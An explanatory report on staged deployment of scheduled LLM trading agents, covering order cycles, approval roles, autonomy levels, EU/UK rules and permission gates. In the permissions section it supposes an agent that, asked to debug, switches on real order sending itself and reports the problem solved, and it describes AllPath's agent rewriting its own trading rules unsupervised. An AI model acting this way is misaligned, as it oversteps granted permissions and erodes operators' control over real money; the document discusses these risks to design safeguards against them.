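# Unattended AI trading agents: staged deployment and when a human should stay in the loop

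## What a scheduled trading agent does in one cycle

A scheduled trading agent is a program that runs at set times, reads a brokerage account and market data, uses a large language model to decide what to do, and sends any resulting order to a broker. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot hold shares or place a trade by itself. An ordinary program, called the runner, starts the agent on schedule, passes it data and sends its orders to the broker. The operator is the person or firm that runs the agent and is responsible for its orders. A cycle is one scheduled run, from starting up and reading the account to recording what happened.

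An agent trades unattended if it can send orders without anyone approving each one or watching the run. Banks, hedge funds and some technically skilled individuals have used automatic trading programs for decades. In 2026 several retail brokers opened their systems to language-model agents, and a customer can now set one up with a few sentences of plain English. A careful operator runs the agent in simulation and approves its orders by hand for a period before letting it trade unattended. Where to keep a person in the loop, and for how long, depends on what can go wrong in a cycle and how much of it can be undone.

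### One cycle, step by step

In an invented example, an agent trades US shares in a $10,000 account. It runs a cycle at 10:00, 11:30, 13:30 and 15:30 New York time on every trading day, within the exchanges' regular session of 9:30 to 16:00. The account holds $6,400 in cash and 40 shares of a software company at $90 each. The operator has written a page of standing instructions for the agent, including "keep about $600 in the retailer". The retailer is a shop chain whose shares cost about $50.

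On Thursday at 10:00 the timer fires, and the runner requests the account's cash, positions and open orders from the broker, usually through an API (a set of commands that one program can send to another). A position is a holding in one security, here the 40 software shares. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and it stays open from when the broker accepts it until it executes, expires or someone cancels it.

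The account has one open order, a stop order. If the software shares fall to $81, the broker sells all 40 at the best price then available, which may be well below $81 after a sudden drop. The broker holds this order, so it works even while the runner is idle. Some stop-loss rules instead depend on the agent's own software to check the price. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 with simulated money at live prices. Its sample strategy file contains a rule to sell all Nvidia shares if the price falls below $170, but AllPath's scheduler, which has to detect the fall, checked prices only every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours. In the four-cycle account, such a rule would go unchecked from 15:30 until 10:00 the next morning.

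Next the runner gathers prices and news, combines them with the account data and standing instructions in one text, and sends this to the model. The model proposes buying 12 shares of the retailer at no more than $50 each, $600 in all. An order with a maximum price like this is called a limit order, while a market order accepts whatever price is available. The model could also validly propose doing nothing.

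Code then checks whether there is enough cash, whether the order is under the size cap, and whether the agent has already traded too often that day. In AllPath every order goes through such checks, and the operator's permission setting determines what happens next. Under "notify" the system only tells the operator that a rule has fired, under "confirm" the order waits in a queue until a person accepts or rejects it, and under "auto" it goes out within the caps. Unlike in the four-cycle account, AllPath's timed checks run on plain code without a model, which matters when interpreting its results. The model talks with the operator, proposes orders in that conversation, and suggests changes to the trading rules at night.

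If the proposal passes, the runner sends the order. The broker may refuse it, for example because the exchange has halted trading in the share. If the broker accepts it, no trade has happened yet. The trade itself, shares exchanged for money at a definite price, is called a fill, and it can be partial. Seven shares might fill at $49.98, for $349.86, while the other five wait for a seller. Acceptance is easy to confuse with a fill. AllPath once displayed an order submitted on a Monday at 16:27 as though it had filled at that time. It actually filled on Tuesday at 09:34, and the label left the operator with what Zhang calls a 17-hour misunderstanding.

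Finally, the runner records the data it read, the model's proposal, the results of the checks, the broker's order number and any fills. The next cycle starts at 11:30, when the runner reads the account again. If it doesn't count the five shares still on order, the agent could buy them again.

The steps differ a good deal in whether the operator can take them back:

| Step | Can the operator undo it? |
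|---|---|
| Reading the account, prices and news | Nothing to undo; the runner can read again |
| The model's proposal | Yes, by discarding it, at the cost of one model call |
| An order waiting for approval | Yes, by rejecting it |
| An order open at the broker | Perhaps; a request to cancel may arrive after the fill |
| A fill | No, outside the rare cases in which an exchange cancels an obviously erroneous trade |
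| The record | A later entry can correct it, but a wrong record may already have misled the next cycle |

After a bad fill, the operator can still trade in the opposite direction, but at a new price, and the account bears the difference. Zhang contrasts this with online shopping search, where a model's mistake produces a worse ranking of products but no lasting harm. A check meant to prevent a loss must therefore run before the order leaves the runner.

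### How a language model differs from a fixed rule

An older trading program might buy a share whenever its 50-day average price rises above its 200-day average. It always produces the same order from the same numbers, and a programmer can predict its orders from the code. Later quantitative systems used machine learning, mostly to forecast prices or returns. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, distinguishes language-model agents by their explicit loop, in which the agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons, trades, and adjusts to the result.

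A language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw among likely candidates, so the same account data and news can lead to a purchase in one run and nothing in the next. Switching to a different model can change the result far more. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* covered Alpha Arena, a set of four contests in which the startup Nof1 gave each of eight leading models $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Newer models have come out since, so the losses are weak evidence about an agent of late 2026, and Bloomberg calls such contests far from academically rigorous. The difference in trade counts is more useful to an operator, because it suggests that tested instructions need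 testing again when the model changes.

The model also reads free text, so unlike a fixed rule about average prices, it can factor in a report that the retailer has recalled a product within seconds of receiving it. Reading free text also exposes the model to reports that are wrong, out of date or written to mislead.

Finally, the model can misread the operator's written instructions. Robinhood, the US retail broker, warns in its disclosures that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on stale information and behave unpredictably, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. In the four-cycle account, "keep about $600 in the retailer" describes a target for the position, but a model could take it to mean "buy $600 of the retailer". On Thursday at 10:00 the account held no retailer shares, so both readings led to the same order, and a person checking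 that order would have found nothing wrong.

### What a schedule changes

The two readings first lead to different actions at 11:30. Under the correct one, the agent does nothing because the account already holds seven shares and has five on order, while under the wrong one it orders another $600 worth. Each such order is small, affordable and matches a line in the instructions. If all of them fill, the eight cycles on Thursday and Friday put $4,800 into the retailer, which is eight times what the operator intended and nearly half the account. An operator who checks the account only on Saturdays will discover this after both days of trading are over.

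A person who misread a note this way would probably notice on the second purchase, but the agent may not, because each cycle can start with no memory of the last except what the runner passes in. Agents that change their own rules carry a further risk, which Zhang describes as compounding a bad judgment before anyone looks. The error then repeats in later cycles and also shapes them.

A schedule also removes a person's decision about when to trade. Someone who opens a broker's app has usually chosen the moment, and may hold off because the company reports earnings in ten minutes or the quoted price looks odd. The timer starts the agent at 13:30 regardless. Any reason to hold off has to be in the code or instructions beforehand, or the model has to identify it unprompted.

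### Approving, watching and reviewing

An operator can guard against such errors in three roles, and they differ in how much damage they can still prevent.

An approver accepts or rejects each order before it goes out. Robinhood customers can require their agents to get this approval, and SiliconANGLE (2026) described a trade preview that appears for approval. Between 10 August and 28 September, AllPath's operator approved eleven stock orders and rejected one. Of the three roles, only the approver can stop the first bad fill. But approval takes time, and an order that made sense at 10:00 may be a poor one when somebody reads it at 13:00. AllPath's approval screen therefore shows the live price beside the price at which the rule fired.

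A watcher lets orders go out but can halt the agent. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade and shows a live feed of the agent's activity, and Robinhood (2026) promised at launch that customers could disable an agent instantly. Each notification arrives with the trade, too late for the watcher to prevent it. A watcher who saw the notification for the 11:30 purchase and halted the agent right away would have kept the retailer position from growing past about $1,200.

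A reviewer reads the record afterwards and changes what happens next. AllPath measures how long that can take. From the evening of 27 August, its operator let the agent's nightly changes to its own trading rules take effect without approval. Over the next five weeks the agent added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang interprets this as oversight that was delayed but not eliminated, and adds that removing a rule does not prove it was bad. The evidence comes from one system and one operator, who is also the paper's first author, with no real money at stake. An agent that runs four times per trading day would complete at least twenty cycles in eight days.

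One operator can hold all three roles at once, each for different actions. People also use "human in the loop" loosely for any of the three, so many public assurances about trading agents are hard to interpret.

### Who uses such agents in late 2026

Most published figures come from Robinhood, which in late May 2026 let customers connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that gives authorised agents access to outside data and services. The Information reported in July that these agents can trade from a dedicated account with a set amount of money, without a human approving each transaction. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 accounts, holding over $100 million, in its second-quarter results. TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) put the number at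 more than 150,000 by the end of September. On the 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said the accounts held over $250 million, according to a Chinese report of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

That is fast growth from a very low base. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in total assets at the end of October, so agents' accounts held about 0.07 per cent of those assets. The average account probably held less than $1,700, well below the $10,000 in the running example. Having such an account also doesn't mean that a customer lets an agent trade unattended. A Robinhood executive told The Information that customers mostly used these accounts to experiment, and that some appeared to use them mainly for research.

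In late September, Robinhood added agents to its own app for customers without technical skills. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a scheduled function called Loops, which can check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions are met, or run a strategy overnight. He also writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia gives the same number for tool queries, which include requests for prices and account balances as well as orders. Across 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 a day each, which is plausible for queries but hardly for trades.

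Other brokers, including Webull, Public and eToro, also let customers connect agents. Moomoo began doing so in April, and its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, told the Wall Street Journal that agents could execute about 20 per cent of the firm's trading volume by the end of the year. That is a forecast from a company that sells the service. The Journal's report, carried by the Hindustan Times, also describes a customer who runs three Claude agents on a schedule: one scans the market regularly, one checks open positions each day before the close, and one writes a weekly performance report.

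Institutions are more cautious. In a February survey cited in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, 55 per cent of asset managers used AI in the investment process for at least one strategy, though this mostly means that AI assists with the work. Market participants in S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow* described using AI to summarise research and find documents, while people made the investment decisions. One exception is an exchange-traded fund that Ai Funds launched in the summer of 2026. The company says the fund's agent makes the decisions itself.

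Newmoney's *Οι AI agents μπαίνουν στα dealing rooms* reported in October that Michael Roberts, who heads corporate and institutional banking at HSBC, thinks agents could be trading bonds at banks within two years, with experienced staff on hand to prevent runaway behaviour. He wants people to stay in the decision loop, which could mean a trader approving every order or a trader watching a screen. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) found traders more doubtful in late November, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships in their trade.

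## Stages from simulation to unattended trading

An operator can widen an agent's permissions in steps instead of deciding once whether to trust it. A stage is a period in which the agent has a fixed set of permissions, limits and human checks. A stage boundary is the point at which those permissions may widen, and only if stated conditions hold. The four-cycle account could pass through seven stages, here with invented dollar limits:

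| Stage | Data | Where an order goes | Limit on real purchases | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past | Simulator | None allowed | Reviews afterwards |
| Dry run | Live | Into the record only | None allowed | Reviews afterwards |
| Paper trading | Live | Simulator | None allowed | Reviews afterwards |
| Approved orders | Live | Broker, after approval | $300 an order, $600 a day | Approves each order |
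| Watched orders | Live | Broker | $300 an order, $600 a day | Watches every cycle |
| Unattended schedule | Live | Broker | $300 an order, $600 a day | Reviews each evening |
| Wider limits | Live | Broker | $600 an order, $1,200 a day | Reviews each evening |

In all seven stages the agent may trade only ordinary US shares, and it cannot change its own rules.

### Three stages without real money

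In a replay, which traders call a backtest, the runner gives the agent past prices, news and account data one cycle at a time, and a simulator works out which orders would have filled. A year of trading is about 1,000 cycles, which might run in a night, so replay is a quick way to check whether an agent tries to spend more cash than it has or mishandles a stock split. The operator can also choose the market conditions. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money, and its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that some UK trading firms deliberately test on periods of high stress.

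Profits in a replay are weak evidence that an agent will make money in live trading. If the replay covers March 2020 and the model's training text describes the crash and the recovery, the model may be remembering the recovery rather than predicting it. The operator can avoid this by replaying only dates after the training data ends, but for a new model that may leave just a few months. A replay can also overstate profits by leaving out trading costs. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of the 80 trading systems in their core group, so a reader can't tell whether the other 33 would still be profitable after fees.

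A dry run is a full cycle on live data in which the runner builds and records the order but doesn't send it. It tests the timer, the data feed, the broker login and the code that turns a proposal into an order. It can't test anything that depends on earlier trades, because the account never changes. For example, if the instruction is "keep about $600 in the retailer", an agent that correctly reads this as a target and one that wrongly reads it as a purchase to make each cycle will both propose 12 shares at 10:00, 11:30, 13:30 and 15:30. A week of dry runs would give the operator twenty sensible-looking proposals without showing which reading the agent uses.

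Paper trading, which uses simulated money at live prices, can show on the first morning whether the agent has understood the instruction. Once the 10:00 order fills, the simulated account holds 12 retailer shares, and the agent should do nothing at 11:30. If it proposes buying 12 more, it has misread the instruction, and the operator can rewrite the instruction without having lost any money.

Fills in paper trading, however, are still based on assumptions. RustyBT's *Production Deployment Guide*, the documentation of a Python trading package, shows a simulated broker that worsens every price by 0.05 per cent to imitate slippage, the gap between the expected price and the actual one. The guide requires average slippage to stay within the backtest's assumptions before a strategy can leave paper trading. If the backtest also assumed 0.05 per cent, the strategy can't fail that test. Learning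 how a broker and a market handle an order requires sending a real one.

### Four stages with real money

The first real order might be for six shares of a retailer at no more than $50 each, and the operator approves it by hand. The broker may refuse the order, fill only four shares, or fill all six at $49.97. The operator can compare the result with what the paper simulator would have produced and check that the runner recorded it correctly.

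Approval also hides the agent's mistakes. When the operator rejects a bad order, it never reaches the account, so no later cycle has to deal with its consequences. If the agent proposes 40 orders and the operator rejects three as mistakes, the account shows no errors even though 7.5 per cent of the proposals were wrong. The runner therefore has to record each proposal before the operator decides on it, and the operator has to count those three rejections as the agent's errors.

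RustyBT has no approval stage. Its guide moves straight from simulation to real orders at 10 per cent of normal size, with a person checking every two hours on the first day. That is reasonable for a fixed trading rule, but a language model's orders are harder to predict, which is a good reason to have a person approve the first few dozen.

In the watched stage, orders go out without approval while the operator sits at the screen for all four cycles. The operator can see whether the whole process works at its real speed and can test the halt button while an agent is trading. Small limits make the stage safer but hide some faults. At 10 per cent of normal size, the $600 retailer position shrinks to a single $50 share, and an order for one whole share can't fill partially, so the stage wouldn't show how the runner handles partial fills.

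Limits can also hide the misread instruction. If the agent still had that fault at this stage, it would buy $300 of the retailer at 10:00 and $300 at 11:30, as it would under the correct reading. It would then try to buy more at 13:30 and 15:30, but the code would refuse both orders because the day's $600 limit had been used up. At the close, the account would hold exactly what the operator wanted. Only the two refused orders in the record would show the fault, so a watcher needs to read refusals as well as trades.

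On the unattended schedule, the limits stay the same but the operator stops watching. New faults appear, often ones the operator had been fixing without much thought, such as an expired login or a laptop that went to sleep. If the agent starts buying the wrong shares at 10:00, it can spend at most $600 before the evening review. The operator learns little from this stage about how the agent would handle larger orders or, if the month is quiet, a crash.

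The last stage is to widen the agent's limits. In a $10,000 account, no order is likely to move the price of a widely traded share, so wider limits mainly increase the possible loss. A larger operator also has to check whether its orders push prices against it. In RustyBT's guide, order size rises from 10 per cent to 35, 65 and then 100 per cent, with at least seven stable days at each level and a check of market impact at 65 per cent. The guide gives no reasons for those percentages or the seven days, so they are best treated as one project's habits.

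### The separate dimensions of autonomy

Trading unattended is only one of the freedoms an operator can give an agent. The operator also decides separately how much money the agent can put at risk, which instruments it may trade (shares, options, cryptocurrencies) and whether it can change its own rules. For example, one agent might trade $300 a day with nobody watching, while another trades $5,000 a day with a person approving every order. It isn't obvious which is more autonomous, and the operator doesn't need to rank them.

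Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by how far a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat this as a choice that is separate from the agent's capability, so a stronger model is not in itself a reason to stop approving its orders. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user:

1. An operator, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
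2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its tasks.
3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or a consequential action needs consent.
5. An observer can read the activity log and switch the agent off, but has no other control.

The idea of such a scale is old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The framework adopts the five roles to classify agents that companies build for themselves, and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

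The five roles fit the seven stages only loosely. The operator is an approver (level 4) in the approved-orders stage and an observer (level 5) in the watched, unattended and wider-limits stages, although those three differ in how soon a person would notice a mistake and how much it could cost. Replay, dry runs and paper trading also count as level 5, since nobody approves anything. Feng and colleagues accept full autonomy more readily in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. The level therefore starts at 5, falls to 4 when real money comes in, and returns to 5, so an operator who planned only by level would miss most of what changes between stages.

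Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether someone can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A purchase that a person approved is just as hard to undo as one that nobody approved. Approval therefore doesn't make a large order safe, and the approved-orders stage still needs its $300 limit.

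It is best to loosen one limit at a time when moving between stages. Suppose the operator stops approving orders and allows options trading on the same Monday, and by Wednesday the account has lost $400. The loss could come from the lack of approval, from options, or from both, and the operator may not be able to tell which from the record. The earlier evidence also becomes harder to use, because forty good share orders under approval are some evidence of how the agent will trade shares without approval, but very little evidence of how it will trade options.

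Widening one dimension at a time takes longer and doesn't test every combination. Four dimensions with two settings each make 16 combinations, but an operator who goes from the most restricted to the least restricted this way passes through only five. The other 11 remain untested, and the operator shouldn't jump to one of them just because each of its settings worked in other combinations. It is safe, though, to tighten one dimension while widening another. For example, the move from paper trading to approved orders introduces real money but also adds a person who checks every order.

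An agent's power to change its own rules calls for the most caution, because the agent can use it to alter the system the operator tested. Each rule that AllPath's agent added at night made the next morning's system slightly different from the one with the good record. The example therefore keeps this power off at every stage. An operator who wants it can add a separate stage in which the agent proposes rule changes and a person approves them.

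Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how much help an agent needs. A tester first runs it with no help on a set of tasks, then adds human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This is sensible in principle, but an operator trading real money has to start with more help and reduce it, because a first run without help could lose a lot of money. A success rate also counts a $5 mistake and a $500 mistake equally.

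### What a stage boundary contains

The operator writes down the conditions for leaving a stage before the stage begins. Otherwise it is easy to choose conditions that the agent has already met. Here is one boundary for the example account, whose operator is an invented person named Ruth Hale:

| Part | From watched orders to the unattended schedule |
|---|---|
| What widens | Attendance only; limits, permitted shares, model version and instructions stay the same |
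| Entry conditions | The agent has completed the required number of watched cycles without a fault. At every close, the runner's record matched the broker's orders, fills and positions. Hale has halted the agent during a live cycle and confirmed that no order followed. Every refused order has an explanation. |
| Who decides | Ruth Hale, on Saturday 6 March, while the market is closed |
| Evidence on file | Records of all cycles, including refused proposals; broker statements; versions of the model, code and instructions; any condition that Hale waived, with her reason |
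| Review date | Saturday 3 April; if Hale doesn't review the agent by then, it returns to watched orders |
| Changes that send it back | New model or instructions: to replay. New data source or broker: to a dry run. An unexplained mismatch between the records: to approved orders. |

The entry conditions in the table all concern the agent's conduct, not profit. RustyBT's guide does include a condition on results, which is that performance after two weeks of paper trading should be within 20 per cent of the backtest's. If performance means returns, passing depends mostly on luck. A strategy that earns an average of 10 per cent a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 10 percentage points, just meets the guide's own minimum for return relative to risk. Over two weeks, it earns about 0.4 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If returns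 follow a bell curve, it will land within 20 per cent of its average only about 3 times in 100, even when it works as intended. The guide also lists "Team confident in live deployment" as a condition, but confidence is hard to check afterwards and can come from two lucky weeks.

Naming the person who decides matters more in a firm, where several people may each assume that someone else gave permission. In a one-person account, the trader makes the decision and may approve unattended trading just because they are tired of watching the screen. Deciding on a Saturday, from a written file, helps a little, but asking a friend to read the file first would help more.

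The review date works as an expiry date. If Hale forgets about it, the agent loses permissions instead of keeping them by default.

Some changes send the agent back to an earlier stage because the old evidence came from a different system. Feng and colleagues apply the same rule in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, although renewal could be faster for a minor change. Hale can also retest minor changes faster. After a small edit to the agent's instructions, an overnight replay and a few days of paper trading may be enough before it returns to its schedule. She should also keep the agent on one exact model version where the provider allows it, because providers sometimes update a model without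 changing its name.

### What EU and UK rules require of trading firms

Algorithmic trading firms are already subject to legal rules of this kind. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The UK kept it after leaving the EU. The official UK copy includes all changes known to be in force by 4 June 2026, but may omit amendments by UK regulators.

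Article 5 requires a firm to set out its testing methods before it deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm. Those methods must ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways, follows the rules of each trading venue (an exchange or similar market) and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must do most of this testing in an environment separate from its live systems. It must also run conformance tests, which check that its software exchanges orders and data correctly with the venue. Someone designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. For every material software change, the firm records the date, what changed, who made the change and who approved it.

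Article 8, on controlled deployment, requires a firm to set limits before an algorithm goes live. These cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues that receive its orders. The EU version, in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms*, lists the same four limits and dates from January 2018. Neither version gives amounts for them. The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring, even for an algorithm that has already worked well on another venue.

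The regulation has counterparts to most parts of Hale's boundary, including the named decision-maker, the record of evidence, the limits, and the new review after a change. But it doesn't require a period in which a person approves each order, and Article 8 doesn't say when a firm may raise its first limits. The seven stages cover both. They fall short on independence, because the regulation tells firms to reduce their dependence on any single person and Hale works alone.

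The FCA's review shows how firms apply these rules. They released new algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one when they took it into a new market. The regulator also found that some firms had no formal written procedure for deployment, and some tested on too narrow a range of market scenarios. It took formal assurances of progress, called attestations, from two firms, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review covers only ten firms. It is good evidence that professionals work this way, but it doesn't compare losses with and without phased deployment, so it can't show how much money the practice saves.

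In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading, including the use of artificial intelligence. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, trading can count as algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out, because the algorithm may already have chosen the price or quantity. A firm whose staff approve an agent's orders therefore can't assume it is outside the rules. The European Commission left a narrow exception to the testing requirements for algorithms that only make investment decisions, with a person executing the orders by non-automated means. Clicking "approve" so that a runner sends the order probably doesn't qualify.

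According to another summary of the briefing, Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, firms must retest an algorithm after any change that may alter its behaviour, risk or compliance, and several small changes can together amount to a material one. An agent that adds a rule to itself every few nights would soon have made a material change.

All these duties fall on investment firms, not on a private person like Hale, who trades her own $10,000 through a US broker. A firm remains fully responsible for complying if it buys an agent from an outside company or gives clients direct electronic access, meaning that clients send orders to a venue under the firm's trading code. If such a client isn't an investment firm itself, the firm providing access is solely responsible for compliance, according to CMS.

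### Does each stage test a different system?

A sceptic could say that the whole sequence gives false comfort, because none of the first five stages tests the agent trading unattended. In a replay the agent sees old data, in a dry run its account never changes, and in paper trading its fills are simulated. In the next two stages, a person first approves each order and removes the agent's mistakes, then watches the orders and is there to repair the software. The documentation of Forven, an open-source program for crypto trading with AI agents, similarly states that backtest and paper results do not predict live performance. Forven runs on paper by default, and the user must deliberately change several settings before it can send a real-money order.

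The objection is a strong reason to doubt a pass but a much weaker reason to doubt a failure. An agent that misreads "keep about $600 in the retailer" in paper trading will very probably misread it with real money, since the model, the instruction and the account data look the same in both. Even a poor simulation can therefore expose a real fault, but passing a stage rules out only the faults that stage could have exposed, so the operator needs to know what each stage leaves out.

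The operator can also make the systems more alike by keeping the model, the instructions, the cycle times and nearly all the runner's code the same from the dry run onwards, and changing only where orders are sent. The operator should remove the words "paper account" from any text the runner sends to the model, because the model might take more risk if it is told that the money isn't real. The remaining differences make a useful checklist for the first days of the next stage. After paper trading, for example, the list begins with partial fills, refusals and fees.

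Keeping an earlier stage running beside the current one also helps. RustyBT has a "shadow" mode that compares the live strategy's trading signals with those of the backtest. Under its guide, the signals should reach at least 95 per cent agreement before real trading begins, and the comparison continues afterwards. If the strategy is a fixed rule, a disagreement suggests faulty data or code, but two copies of a language model can disagree by chance. Suppose an operator sends the model the same recorded input twenty times, and it proposes a purchase 17 times and nothing three times. At those rates, two separate runs would agree only about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), even without any fault. An operator using a shadow copy must therefore measure this ordinary disagreement first, then look for a change in it.

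Every new stage will still run something for the first time with real consequences. The sequence ensures that the first real fill comes from a $300 order that a person has read, and that the first order without approval goes out while someone is ready to halt the agent. This protection holds even if the earlier stages predicted nothing about the later ones. But it reduces the loss from a mistake only while the limits and the halt work, and it is no evidence that the strategy will make money.

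## Switching on the schedule

Installing a trading agent and letting it trade are separate decisions, but with badly designed software, installing the agent can be enough to start real trading. Suppose Ruth Hale buys a new laptop while her agent is still in paper trading, and installs the runner on it. The installer adds the four daily cycles to the laptop's timer and finds the broker login she copied across. She hasn't copied her settings file yet, so the runner uses its defaults. If the default is to send orders, the agent can make its first real purchase at 10:00 the next morning. Running a single cycle to test the software could also cause a real purchase.

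Opt-in scheduling prevents both accidents. A new installation does nothing by itself, a test run sends nothing, and the operator has to switch on each further step.

### Three permissions

An agent needs three permissions before it can trade unattended:

- The timer permission lets the runner start a cycle without anyone pressing a button.
- The sending permission lets the runner pass orders to a real broker.
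- The no-approval permission lets those orders go out without a person accepting them.

Each is off by default, and the runner treats a missing or unreadable setting as off. With these defaults, nothing would have happened at 10:00 on Hale's new laptop.

A single switch marked "live" would turn on all three together and take Hale from paper trading straight to the unattended schedule. With separate permissions, she can give each stage its own combination:

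| Stage | Run on a timer | Send orders | Send without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run and paper trading | Yes | No | No |
| Approved orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watched orders | Yes | Yes | For one cycle at a time |
| Unattended schedule and wider limits | Yes | Yes | Until the review date |

The watched and unattended stages differ only in how long the permission to trade without approval lasts. The runner can't detect whether Hale is at her desk, so in the watched stage she confirms on screen that she is there shortly before each cycle, and the permission lapses when the cycle ends. If she has gone out, the orders wait for her approval.

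When everything is off by default, an operator may think something is on when it isn't. AllPath, the paper-trading agent described earlier, monitors only strategies marked active. Zhang reports that all four live strategies once sat in draft for days with their stop-losses switched off, while every page displayed them as normal. No automatic check caught this, and the operator found it by hand. AllPath now puts a "not monitored" badge on such strategies and shows how many minutes ago it last checked prices. Hale's runner could similarly message her each morning with the permissions in force and the time of the next cycle.

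### Two gates in a working system

The Agentic Trading Lab is a research tool that can connect language-model agents to a real Robinhood account. According to its guide, FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, even after a brokerage account is connected, an order reaches the market only if the user has separately ticked a box for that particular agent and whoever runs the server has turned on execution, which is off by default.

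A program that starts a run can also ask for a dry run, which overrides an open server gate:

| Agent's box | Server execution | Dry run requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ticked | On or off | Yes or no | No live run |
| Ticked | Off | Yes or no | Orders built and checked, none sent |
| Ticked | On | Yes | Orders built and checked, none sent |
| Ticked | On | No | Orders sent |

The request can only make a run more cautious. If a faulty program requests real orders while server execution is off, the Lab still reads the real account, gets orders from the model and checks them with Robinhood, but it records each one as skipped. The web page has no control for the server gate, so a user can't open it with a stray click. If the same person runs and uses the server, though, the two gates protect more against accidents than against bad judgment.

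The design has two gaps for someone who wants to run an agent on a schedule. It has no separate permission for trading without approval, so once both gates are open, any order that passes the automatic checks goes out. The server gate also covers every agent at once. Suppose Hale ticked the box for an experimental agent in January, when execution was off and the agent could only produce a list of skipped orders. If she opens the server gate in March for a different agent, the experimental one can trade real money the next time she runs it. She should check which agents are already ticked before she opens the gate.

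### Where the operator stores a permission

These settings protect the account only if the agent can't change them. Some language-model agents can edit files and could do harm while trying to help. Suppose Hale asks one to find out why no orders are reaching the broker. It finds that order sending is turned off in the runner's settings, turns it on, and reports that it has solved the problem.

AllPath has to deal with this directly because its agent can revise its own trading rules. A strategy file holds the reason for the position, the rules, an authorisation level ("notify", "confirm" or "auto") and the status. The agent may propose changes only to the reason and the rules, and code rejects any proposal to change the authorisation level or the status. The agent can therefore tighten a stop-loss, but it can't promote a strategy from "confirm" to "auto" or take one out of monitoring. Only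 the operator can change the order caps, the choice of model and the access keys. Even the operator can't switch from paper to real trading through AllPath's web page, so an intruder who gets into that page can't do so either.

The code runs these checks when the agent proposes a change and again when it applies the change. The second time, it also requires the current file to match, byte for byte, the one the agent started from. Suppose the agent drafts a revision on Tuesday afternoon and Hale pauses the strategy that evening. The draft still has the old status, "active", so applying it on Wednesday would switch the strategy back on. But Hale's pause changed the file, so AllPath leaves the draft in the queue. This kind of protection is easy to get wrong. Before release, a reviewer assigned to attack the system found a hole that could have let a revision change the authorisation.

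Even when the authorisation is frozen, an agent that can revise its rules can change what the authorisation covers. If a strategy is on "auto" and the agent changes "sell half after a 10 per cent fall" to "sell everything after a 1 per cent fall", the new rule can also trade without approval. During the five weeks in which AllPath's agent could revise its rules unsupervised, it changed the conditions of rules 67 times and their actions 19 times, all with the authorisation frozen. An operator who allows such revisions has to decide whether the authorisation applies to the strategy in general or only to the rules as they stood when she granted it.

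A stricter design prevents the agent from even requesting some changes. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes STEWARD, a system of nine language-model agents that trades shares in a paper account. One component proposes changes to the other agents' instructions and must choose each target from a fixed list. The list omits the two agents that enforce risk discipline, so a proposal to rewrite their instructions is invalid from the start.

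Hale's agent needs even less access. The model can return its proposals as text and have no file access, while the runner keeps the settings and the broker login under a separate user account on the laptop.

### Permissions that expire

If Hale stores an end date with each permission, the runner can enforce her review date by comparing the end date with today's date before every order. Her permission for the unattended schedule to trade without approval runs from Monday 8 March to Saturday 3 April 2027, which covers 19 trading days and 76 cycles. It ends on a Saturday so that it can't lapse during a cycle.

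A shorter permission works well for a single decision. In AllPath, the operator can approve an order through a link in a notification. The link expires after 24 hours and works only once, even if the order fails, so nobody can retry the order from an old notification.

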